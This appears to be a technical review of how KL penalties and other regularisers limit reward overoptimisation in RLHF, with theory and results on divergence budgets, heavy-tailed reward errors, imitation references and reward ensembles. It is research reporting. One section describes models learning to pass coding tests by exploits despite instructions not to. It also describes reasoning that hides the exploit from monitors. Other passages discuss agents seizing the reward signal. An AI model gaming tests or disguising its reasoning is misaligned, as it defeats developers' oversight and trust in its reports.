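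One drawback of a tighter limit on divergence was that the implied rewards depended more on response length, at every model size. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a policy that can change only a little relies more on simple features, which may be the wrong ones.

### How large should the budget be?

If a penalty mainly determines where training stops, developers still need to choose the stopping point. Aouad and colleagues relate this choice to the amount of preference data. They use an idealised setting where true rewards are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The reference policy chooses responses without any information about their rewards. A second policy uses the preference data to choose better responses, but can diverge from the reference by at most $K$ nats on average.

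The proof that $K$ limits the gain starts from a standard inequality. For any two distributions $P$ and $Q$ and any function $f$,

$$E_P[f]\le \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)+\log E_Q[e^f]$$

Let $P$ describe the rewards and choices under the second policy and $Q$ those under the reference, and let $f=t(r-\mu)$ for some positive number $t$. Since the reference ignores the rewards, the reward of its chosen response is an ordinary normal variable, and the last term is $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives

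$$\text{gain}\le\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This holds for every $t$, and the right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where the two terms are equal. The gain is therefore at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The proof does not rely on errors in the learned reward, so the bound applies even to a policy optimized for the true reward. Doubling the largest possible gain requires four times the divergence. This matches Gao and colleagues' experiments, where reward initially rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence.

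The limit set by the amount of data also applies, with $M$ comparisons and a fraction $p$ of responses relevant to each prompt. Together, the two limits are

$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Once $K$ reaches $\log(1+2pM)$, more divergence cannot increase the maximum gain. The budget should therefore grow with $\log M$. Doubling the data adds about 0.7 nats to the budget, and increasing it tenfold adds 2.3 nats. If $p$ is 1, going from 100,000 comparisons to 200,000 raises the budget from 12.2 to 12.9 nats and the maximum gain by about 3%.

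Intuitively, the logarithm appears because a budget of $\log(2M)$ nats is just enough for the policy to always give a response that the reference produces once in $2M$ samples. Since $M$ comparisons contain at most $2M$ different responses, this budget lets the policy be about as selective as the data can support.

The rule is more useful for deciding how a budget should grow than how large it should be. With 100,000 comparisons, it supports a budget of 12.2 nats if $p$ is 1 but only 5.3 nats if $p$ is 0.001, and there is no obvious way to measure $p$ for a real reward model. Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and policies that come within a constant factor of the bound. The data term in that guarantee is $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$, which grows by only 0.35 nats when the data double.

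The theory also explains why true reward would level off as the KL budget grows better than it explains why true reward would fall. In the theory's construction, unfamiliar responses never get undeserved high scores, so extra budget adds nothing but does no harm. Real reward models can give unfamiliar responses high scores they don't deserve.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label comparisons and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on them. They increased $M$ from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n achieved across the values of $n$ they tried.

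For the smallest proxies, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak reward, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for a line in $M$, so returns clearly diminish quickly. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the predicted $\sqrt{\log M}$. With the two larger proxies and noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit significantly better than $\log M$. Across all combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimisation method, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained at least 94.7% of the variation. The gold scores for individual prompts were somewhat skewed, so the pattern doesn't seem to require exactly normal rewards.

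These fits cover how high the gold reward rises, not the divergence at which it peaks, so the 0.7 nats per doubling is a prediction of the theory. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train any policies with reinforcement learning. They used best-of-n and, as an alternative, reweighted the same samples according to the closed-form optimum. PPO uses more divergence, which is a reason to be careful about applying the resulting budgets to it.

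### Penalising steep rewards instead of distance

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards*, replaced the KL penalty with one that does not depend on a reference policy. They argue that exploits are often sharp peaks in the learned reward. Strange formatting may greatly increase a wrong answer's score, for example, while the true reward should be similar for similar answers. Their objective is

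$$E_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)]-\gamma\,\|\nabla J\|^2$$

where $\nabla J$ is the gradient of the expected learned reward with respect to the policy's parameters, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. A large gradient means that small changes to the parameters would change the reward a lot, so the penalty favours flatter regions. The code estimates its effect by computing a second gradient at slightly shifted parameters. In one set of runs this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is little compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

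They compared the methods on Qwen 2.5 models. The table shows the win rate against reference responses on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and accuracy on the test questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Task and source of reward | Policy size | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
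| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, fixed rules | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, fixed rules | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K, language model as judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, language model as judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty made the largest difference where the reward was easy to exploit. In that setting, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge model was given the correct answer and rated each response from 1 to 5. Without regularisation, training produced answers full of brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge wrongly rated highly. When fixed rules checked the answer and its format instead, the KL penalty lowered the smaller policy's score by 8 percentage points and made almost no difference to the larger one's. Gradient regularisation did better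 than the KL penalty in every comparison.

The AlpacaFarm results also suggest that a KL penalty does more than early stopping. Ackermann and colleagues stopped the runs early based on their win rate during training, and the KL penalty still added 4 to 9 points. Some of this gain may come from tuning, because they searched for the best penalty strength and the unregularised runs had no equivalent setting. GPT-4.1 Nano also supplied the preferences as well as judging the final responses, so the win rates would not reveal its own mistakes. On GSM8K with the judge, however, stopping earlier would have recovered part of the loss, because the unregularised 0.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy peaked early and then fell.

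They also tested reference resets with a learned reward, on summarisation with a gold reward model. Compared with a fixed KL penalty, resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 78.1%. Resets made no useful difference to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, at 82.0% against 82.5%. In the closed-form solution, resetting is equivalent to weakening the penalty, but no fixed penalty strength they tried on the 1-billion-parameter model matched the resets.

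Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to the long training between resets. As the reward levelled off in each stage, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own responses.

Their theory assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, but changing one digit can make a correct mathematical answer wrong. Gradient regularisation also doesn't protect against a broad, flat region that the reward model overrates, and it could even favour one. They didn't observe this problem in their experiments, but their largest policy had only 3 billion parameters and every task required only a single response.

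### Reward hacking on coding tasks

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) reports experiments at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in which a KL penalty usually failed to prevent reward hacking. The researchers trained four open models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on difficult programming problems. A model could pass the tests for any problem by using one of three exploits, such as ending the program before the tests ran. In the main experiments, the system prompt described the exploits and told the model not to use them. The model earned 4 points for passing the tests and 1 for presenting its reasoning in the right format.

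All four models learned to exploit the tests under most of the penalty strengths tried ($\beta=0$, 0.005 and 0.02). In a separate sweep up to $\beta=0.1$ on a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, hacking appeared sooner and more consistently with weaker penalties. But Golechha and colleagues found similar hacking rates at $\beta=0$ and $\beta=0.02$ on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model.

The $\beta\ln k$ rule may explain this. If an exploit earns 4 more points than an honest failure and $\beta$ is 0.02, the optimal policy is more likely to produce the exploit unless the reference is at least $e^{200}$ times less likely to produce it than the honest failure. At $\beta=0.1$ the factor is still $e^{40}$. These numbers are rough because the training algorithm rescales rewards, but such penalties are tiny compared with the reward at stake.

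The penalty had a clearer effect on the models' written reasoning. With the penalty, a model often reasoned as though it were solving the problem honestly and then submitted an exploit, a mismatch that UK AISI calls *unfaithful* reasoning. In a follow-up published in June 2026, three training runs of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model with different random seeds consistently showed more unfaithful reasoning with the penalty. For Qwen-2.5-32B, with one run per setting, the rate of unfaithful reasoning rose from about 70% to nearly 100%.

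The likely cause is that the penalty covers the reasoning as well as the code. The exploit requires code that differs from the reference model's, but the policy can write it without reasoning about it, since the same three tricks work on every problem. The policy can therefore keep the full reward and incur a smaller penalty by writing reasoning like the reference model's. This is UK AISI's leading explanation, but it hasn't ruled out others. Applying the penalty only to the code roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning. Deducting half a point for unfaithful reasoning almost eliminated it, although training directly on a monitor's verdict may teach a model to fool the monitor.

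This is a serious drawback for developers who read a model's reasoning to catch reward hacking. Removing the penalty may have a drawback too, since models that hacked with faithful reasoning showed misaligned behaviour about three times as often in UK AISI's other tests.

The implementation may also have affected these results. Golechha and colleagues built on TRL, which Shah and colleagues cite as one of the public libraries with incorrect KL gradient estimators. They also used a GRPO-style penalty, and the default version of that penalty restrains an exploit only weakly once it has become common. A correctly implemented penalty might therefore restrain an exploit more strongly at the same $\beta$, but it would still apply to the reasoning.

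## When can a policy stay close to its reference and still exploit the reward?

A much stricter limit might have prevented the hacking in UK AISI's experiments, but in theory even a strict limit can fail, for two reasons. Some errors in the learned reward may be so large that a policy can exploit them while almost never departing from the reference. The reference may also only imitate the people whose behaviour the developers trust, and give some probability to things those people would never do.

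### Rare errors of enormous size

A quantity $X$ is *heavy-tailed* if its extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential. For every $a>0$,

$$e^{at}\,P(X>t)\to\infty\quad\text{as }t\to\infty$$

Kwa and colleagues proved that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any reward level and any positive KL limit, some policy has an average learned reward above that level and a KL divergence from the reference below that limit. Financial returns are a standard example of heavy tails, while normal distributions are light-tailed.

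Suppose that, for responses from the reference, the error in the learned reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$ for every $t$ above 1. The average error is then 2, and one response in a million has an error above 1,000. If a policy produces such responses one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves like the reference, the average score rises by about 2, because errors above 1,000 average 2,000 in this distribution. The divergence is about $0.001\times\ln 1000$, or 0.007 nats, less a small correction because all other responses become slightly less likely.

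| Errors the policy favours | Chance under the reference | Chance under the policy | Rise in mean learned reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 0.0059 |
| above 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million | 2 | 0.000013 |
| above 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 0.0017 |

The policy in the last row gains a hundred times as much as the one in the first row, with less than a third of the divergence. If the reward were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ bound implies that a policy within 0.0059 nats of the reference could raise the average reward by at most 0.11.

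The general proof uses the same construction. Choose a gain $c$ and a threshold $t$, and scale up the responses scoring above $t$ until their total probability is $c/t$. The average rises by roughly $c$ or more, and the divergence is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{P(X>t)}$$

With an exponential tail, $P(X>t)=e^{-t}$, the logarithm equals $t$, so this KL term is $c$ nats at any threshold. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL term approaches zero as the threshold rises. This slower growth also makes the closed-form optimum's normalising constant $Z$, the reference's average of $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, infinite at every $\beta$, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

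The argument about distributions of scores extends easily to language models. A language model builds a response by appending tokens, which is a deterministic process, and the score depends only on the finished text. So for any distribution over texts, some policy produces it. The proof relies on this determinism, so it doesn't establish what happens when an agent's actions have unpredictable results.

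Kwa and colleagues also proved that when a policy's divergence from the reference is small, the average of a light-tailed quantity stays close to its value under the reference. So if the true reward is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, some policies have an enormous learned reward but a true reward no better than the reference's. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

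Their last theorem on KL penalties is more encouraging. If the error $e$ and the true reward $r$ are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward under the optimal policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens. The optimum multiplies each response's probability by $e^{(r+e)/\beta}$, which is the product of $e^{r/\beta}$ and $e^{e/\beta}$. Because $r$ and $e$ are independent, the policy shifts towards high true rewards exactly as it would with no error.

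### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked approximately normal. The larger model's scores also looked approximately normal on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. Its scores on random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but the results did not rule out a light tail.

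Sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so they also ran a search that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the 7-billion-parameter model's score. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model, which has a probability of about $e^{-1340}$ of producing that sequence. A policy that gave this response 1% of the time would be 13 nats from the reference and would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, far less reward per nat than in the first row of the table.

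These tests suggest that catastrophic Goodhart is unlikely for those two models, at least through exploits the search could find. The tests can't measure errors directly because the true reward is unknown, but a heavy-tailed error would usually make the score heavy-tailed too. The search also covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. Kwa and colleagues expect heavier tails when rewards come from outcomes in the world, such as a trading agent's profits.

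Light tails don't guarantee safety either, because real errors are probably not independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example where the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Middling responses, with a true reward between -1 and 1, have a normal error with variance 4, and all other responses have no error. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling responses with large errors. As the cut-off rises, the average true reward of responses that pass it approaches a limit of 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but middling responses with a higher true reward pass the cut-off more easily, which pushes the average to the top of the middling range.) They think this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

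### Would training find these policies?

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may never reach one. Kwa and colleagues note that when the penalty has a fixed $\beta$, the learned reward and the divergence will more likely grow together, which would allow the true reward to improve. They are more worried about a fixed limit on the divergence. In their informal model, a policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits an error, and how extreme the exploits are. Once exploits account for most of the learned reward, lowering the quality of ordinary responses reduces that reward less than exploiting less often does.

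A reader of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the forum post on these results, objected that developers would notice the exploit. The policy would have to stumble on it during training to learn it, and a score large enough to change the policy despite being so rare would be an obvious outlier. In the example above, a response scoring over 1,000 would be hard to miss among scores that average about 2. The reply conceded the point for present methods and changed a claim that detection could be impossible to say that it could be difficult. The remaining worry, which is much more speculative than the theorem, was about future systems that work out the reward function and go straight to an extreme exploit they have never tried, or whose training developers can't inspect.

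Another reader asked what happens if the true reward is heavy-tailed too. Almost anything can happen, because a KL limit doesn't restrict the average of either the true reward or the error. If the two are independent and training simply selects high scores, the one with the heavier tail dominates. The reply was a prediction that the error would usually have the heavier tail, mainly because Goodhart's law is so common in practice. The reader wasn't convinced, and neither side had measurements.

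The simplest remedy is to bound the learned reward, since a bounded quantity can't have a heavy tail. Researchers training agents on Atari games routinely clip score changes to between -1 and 1. Clipping is a problem when extreme outcomes matter, because a trading agent, for example, could receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one. The bound also has to apply to each score. If developers instead apply a bounded function to the *average* learned reward, a policy near the ceiling can improve its objective only by reducing its divergence from the reference, which favours rare and extreme exploits.

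### Limiting the largest change

The forum post also suggests capping how many times more likely a response can become than it was under the reference. With a cap of 10, the most exploitative policy in the example would draw only from the 10% of responses with the largest errors, which average 6.3. Best-of-n sampling already has such a cap, because it can't make any response more than $n$ times as likely.

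Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study a smoother version of this idea. They replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha>1$:

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha-1}$$

KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a huge ratio on a rare response adds little. The Rényi divergence averages a power of the ratio before taking the logarithm. It approaches KL as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and order 2 is closely related to the chi-squared penalty. At order 3, the three policies in the table have divergences of 3.5, 6.9 and 13.8 nats, so more extreme exploits now receive larger penalties.

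Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits the average learned reward for tails such as $e^{-\sqrt t}$, which are heavy but lighter than any power law. The $1/t^2$ tail in the example is heavier than their theorem allows, but Hölder's inequality still gives a limit for it at any Rényi order above 2. At order 3, a budget of 1 nat keeps the average error below 5, whereas no KL budget limits it.

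They had to create the heavy tails artificially for their experiments, by raising the size of each score from a small reward model to a power of up to 10. This preserves the ranking of responses but lets a few extreme scores dominate training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on these scores and used a larger reward model as the gold standard. With a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it generally rose and levelled off.

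They also trained a policy to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model that received only the response's tokens, not the prompt. Under such attacks, nonsense can earn high scores. With a KL penalty, the attacked model's scores kept rising while those of a separate reward model eventually fell. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, both sets of scores rose and then stabilised. Under the KL penalty, the attacked model's scores had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, which is a weaker condition than the theorem's definition of heavy-tailed.

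Zhang and colleagues' comparison does not separate the shape of the penalty from its strictness. They kept the penalty coefficient at 1 for every order, and a given policy's Rényi divergence from its reference never decreases as the order rises, so the higher orders were also stricter penalties. Part of the benefit may have come from the policy staying closer to its reference. The theory of KL penalties is also incomplete. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for learning with imperfect reward models, but assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails as an open problem.

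### The reference is only an imitation

The other theoretical problem arises even when every reward lies between 0 and 1. Developers want the policy to stay close to behaviour they trust, which for a language model usually means human behaviour. But the reference is a model trained to predict what people write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can be close to that model and still be very far from the people that model imitates.

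Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, and the imitator takes it 1% of the time. The KL divergence of the person from the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual training measure. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes takes an action the person never takes. A policy that takes the action 10% of the time would still diverge from the imitator by only 0.14 nats.

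Training an imitator reduces the forward KL divergence, and divergence in this direction increases very little when the imitator gives a small probability to actions the person never takes. A policy trained for reward can then learn to take those actions.

More data would remove such leftovers in familiar situations. Cohen and colleagues argue that it can't remove them in new ones, even for a very careful imitator. They consider a Bayesian imitator, which assigns a weight to every program that could be generating the person's behaviour. Each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight. Any program that predicts the person well has a modified version with an added instruction to start maximising the reward once some event $E$ occurs. If $E$ has never occurred, both programs have made identical predictions, so past data can't change their relative weight, which depends only on the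 length of the added instruction.

If the instruction takes $\Delta$ extra bits, the imitator assigns at least $2^{-\Delta}$ probability to maximising the reward after $E$. A policy that does so with certainty therefore has a KL divergence of at most $\Delta\ln 2$ nats from the imitator, or 13.9 nats for 20 extra bits. This bound covers the policy's whole future because, after the switch, the imitator assigns increasing probability to the new behaviour continuing. Until $E$ occurs, the policy can copy the imitator, which adds no KL divergence and leaves its KL budget for afterwards.

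In their main theorem, Cohen and colleagues prove that after an unprecedented event, some policy has an expected reward as near the maximum as desired and only a limited divergence. The limit is the combined length of three programs, plus a fixed overhead for the search. One program computes the reward, another recognises the event, and the third specifies how much reward to aim for, in a form that depends on the imitator's predictions so far. The bound doesn't depend directly on how long the agent runs or how much training data the imitator had. More data rules out some simple events by making them familiar, but the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Reaching step $10^{12}$ is a simple event of this kind, because round numbers are easy to describe even when they are large.

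The theorem makes strong assumptions. The ideal imitator is uncomputable, and the agent has to be capable enough to find a near-optimal strategy. The result is worrying only if near-maximal reward means bad behaviour, for example because the surest way to get it is to take control of the reward signal. A budget of 20 nats is about 29 bits, or less than four bytes of code, and a program that recognises an event and plans for reward would normally be much longer, so the theorem doesn't show that the budgets developers use today are unsafe. Its more lasting lesson is that collecting more human data doesn't justify a much larger budget.

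Cohen and colleagues show that replacing the KL limit with a limit on total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability, would be worse. Only reward-maximising actions would become more likely, even if the reference were a perfect copy of the trusted person.

### A teacher that says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. The policy wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. Mixtral was also the reference policy. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier scored how positive the reply was from 0 to 1, and the policy received that score as its reward. Conversations ended at 256 tokens.

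A constant penalty per token proved hard to tune. Once the policy found a rewarding strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning at all. The researchers instead built the policy so that its divergence over a whole conversation couldn't exceed a budget of 10 or 20 nats. They ran three experiments with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of those four because the policy had learned too little.

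The trained teachers mostly stopped talking. When the teacher's line was empty, the student's reply tended to be empty too, and the classifier scored that reply as neutral, worth 0.5. Empty turns were also short, so more of them fit, which meant more rewards. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the policy used much of the budget in the first few turns to establish mutual silence, and continuing the silence added almost no further KL divergence. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it achieved silence only some of the time.

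In pairwise comparisons of conversations, GPT-3.5-turbo judged the original model better than the 10-nat policy 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat policy 89% of the time. It judged the 10-nat policy better than the 20-nat policy 82% of the time.

With a KL budget of 10 nats, a policy can always produce an event that has a probability of 1 in 22,000 under its reference. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the policy is further from human behaviour than from Mixtral, as the theory predicts.

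When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversations but kept the same total budget, the average divergence per token halved, but the teacher's behaviour did not become more normal. Empty lines were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The average divergence per token can therefore be low even if the policy used its budget at the start to make a lasting change, so they recommend tracking the total.

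The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence was a simple policy, but its simplicity did not come from maximising the reward, and no unprecedented event triggered it. Language models also tend to continue any pattern that has begun to repeat, and this tendency, rather than careful Bayesian reasoning, could explain why staying silent added so little KL divergence. Nor is 10 nats a small divergence for a conversation, since best-of-n sampling reaches about the same value when choosing from 60,000 responses. Cohen and colleagues judged the models of 2024 too weak to show the predicted failure in full, and that judgement is the part of the paper most likely to become outdated.

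### A reference that asks for help

One proposed solution is to change the reference. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of all its hypotheses, so an action keeps some probability if any hypothesis gives it some. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) introduced a *pessimistic* imitator, which considers only the hypotheses with enough weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability.

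Suppose there are two equally plausible hypotheses about what a person would do.

| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 70% | 30% | 0% | |
| Hypothesis 2 | 60% | 30% | 10% | |
| Average | 65% | 30% | 5% | |
| Pessimistic imitator | 60% | 30% | 0% | 10% |

If hypothesis 1 is correct, the person never takes action C. The average still allows C, and a policy could exploit that, but the pessimistic imitator excludes C.

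As long as the correct hypothesis is among those considered, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. A policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a limit on the first also limits the second. Developers can make the chance of ever dropping the correct hypothesis as small as they like by lowering the weight needed for inclusion, but the imitator then considers more hypotheses, which disagree more often, so it asks for help more often.

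The requests become rarer, because the sum over all time of the cube of the probability of asking is finite, but the decline can be slow. A probability that shrinks as $t^{-0.34}$ would satisfy this bound, and after a million steps such an imitator would still ask about once every 110 steps.

Nobody could run this imitator as defined, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test. Several separately trained models could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but the guarantee fails if the correct hypothesis is not among them. Where mistakes could be catastrophic, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse the approach without a strong argument that the models cover the important possibilities. The imitator also needs someone available to answer its queries.

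A more basic objection is that we want AI systems to do things people can't do. We can recognise a cure for malaria without being able to describe the steps towards it, so a reward may extend to new situations where imitation can't. It is also unclear how a system could usefully ask for help with a step that no person understands. But a learned reward also has to extrapolate from limited data, and it isn't obvious that it does so more safely than a model of normal behaviour. Cohen and colleagues accept that their method would limit performance, and aim for systems that are somewhat better than people and not catastrophic.

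Later work keeps the request for help but changes what triggers it. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, give an agent a prior that allows for a very large negative reward, $-L$, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent that is earning high rewards then has little to gain from a novel scheme and, as far as it knows, a great deal to lose. If $L$ is 10,000, a one-in-a-thousand chance of the worst outcome lowers expected reward by 10, while one step can add at most 1. The agent can hand control to a trusted mentor instead of trying the scheme.

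*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can learn to perform well where some mistakes are permanent, while the fraction of steps on which it asks a mentor for help shrinks toward zero. The result assumes that the agent can transfer what it learns between similar situations.

Mentors may be too expensive to use at scale, so *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but can decline to act, for a safe reward of zero. Caution works when new inputs resemble familiar ones often enough. If every input is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to learn which actions are worthwhile. The paper's guarantee also weakens exponentially with the number of input dimensions, which makes it hard to apply to language models.

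## How do conservative objectives mark down uncertain rewards?

A conservative objective lowers the learned reward where there is little evidence for it, so the policy gains less from responses that may be overrated. Unlike asking a mentor for help, this doesn't require anyone to be available to answer.

### Acting on a lower bound

Suppose that a policy's average learned reward, $\hat J(\pi)$, differs from its average true reward, $J(\pi)$, by at most a margin $b(\pi)$. The margin is small for policies that behave like the training data and large for others. Let $\pi_g$ be the policy with the highest learned reward, and $\pi_c$ any policy to compare it with. Since either policy's estimate could be off by its margin, the best available guarantee is

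$$J(\pi_g)\ge J(\pi_c)-b(\pi_c)-b(\pi_g)$$

The last term causes the trouble, because the most overrated policies tend to be those with large margins.

A conservative developer instead picks the policy $\pi_\ell$ with the highest *lower confidence bound*, $\hat J(\pi)-b(\pi)$. Then

$$J(\pi_\ell)\ge \hat J(\pi_\ell)-b(\pi_\ell)\ge \hat J(\pi_c)-b(\pi_c)\ge J(\pi_c)-2b(\pi_c)$$

The first and last steps use the margins, and the middle step holds because $\pi_\ell$ has the highest lower bound. The final bound does not include the margin of $\pi_\ell$, so $\pi_\ell$ is nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well, even if they cover other policies poorly. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, call this kind of guarantee the gold standard for learning from a fixed dataset.

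The idea comes from *offline reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from recorded behaviour and can't try anything out. It often estimates an action's value from the estimated value of the best action that could follow, so one overestimate spreads back to the steps before it. Conservative Q-Learning, a method from 2020, adds a training term that lowers the estimated values of actions the policy currently favours and raises those of actions in the records, without explicitly computing a margin.

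A reward model fitted to a fixed set of comparisons has the same weakness. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, whose four-action example showed how a greedy policy can fail, also gave a conservative method with the same kind of guarantee, but only for policies that are linear in known features. The main difficulty for language models is finding a usable margin.

### Three rules for an ensemble

One approach is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five models on the same comparisons with the same settings. Only the random seed differed, which changed the order of the data and the starting weights of the layer that outputs the score. The hope is that the comparisons lead all five models to give similar scores to familiar responses, while their scores for unfamiliar ones differ. Coste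 and colleagues gave every model all the data because reward models trained on less perform worse.

They compared three ways to turn $k$ scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ into one reward:

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_i R_i\qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\min_i R_i\qquad R_{\text{var}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i\left(R_i-R_{\text{mean}}\right)^2$$

Suppose four models give a response a reward of 7.5 and the fifth gives it 0, which is the response's true reward. The mean is 6. Averaging reduces the effect of any single model's mistake, but it isn't conservative, because one badly mistaken model can still raise the reward. The worst-case rule gives 0, and it prevents overestimation as long as at least one model does not overrate the response. The variance is 9, so the third rule with $\lambda=0.5$ gives $6-4.5=1.5$.

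The worst-case rule has no coefficient to tune, but a larger ensemble makes it more conservative. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest of 5 is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 10 about 1.5. Because the rule uses only the lowest score, one model that wrongly gives a good response a low score is enough to give that response a low reward.

Another problem with the variance rule is that the right $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the ranking of responses unchanged but quadruples the variance, so $\lambda$ has to halve to keep the same balance. A value that worked for one reward model may therefore be far too large or too small for another.

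### One formula behind the rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived all three rules from a single formula. They treat the reward of each response as a probability distribution $p$ instead of a number. An imaginary opponent may replace $p$ with a gloomier distribution $Q$, but has to pay for the change in KL divergence. The *effective reward* is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

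$$\tilde r=\min_Q\left\{E_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\right\}$$

The algebra is the same as for the KL-penalised policy, with the sign of the reward reversed. Let $Q^*$ be the distribution proportional to $p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}$. Then

$$E_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)-\beta\log E_p\!\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

Only the first term on the right depends on the opponent's choice, and it is zero when $Q=Q^*$. The effective reward is therefore

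$$\tilde r=-\beta\log E_p\!\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

If $p$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expectation equals $e^{-\mu/\beta+\sigma^2/2\beta^2}$, which gives

$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

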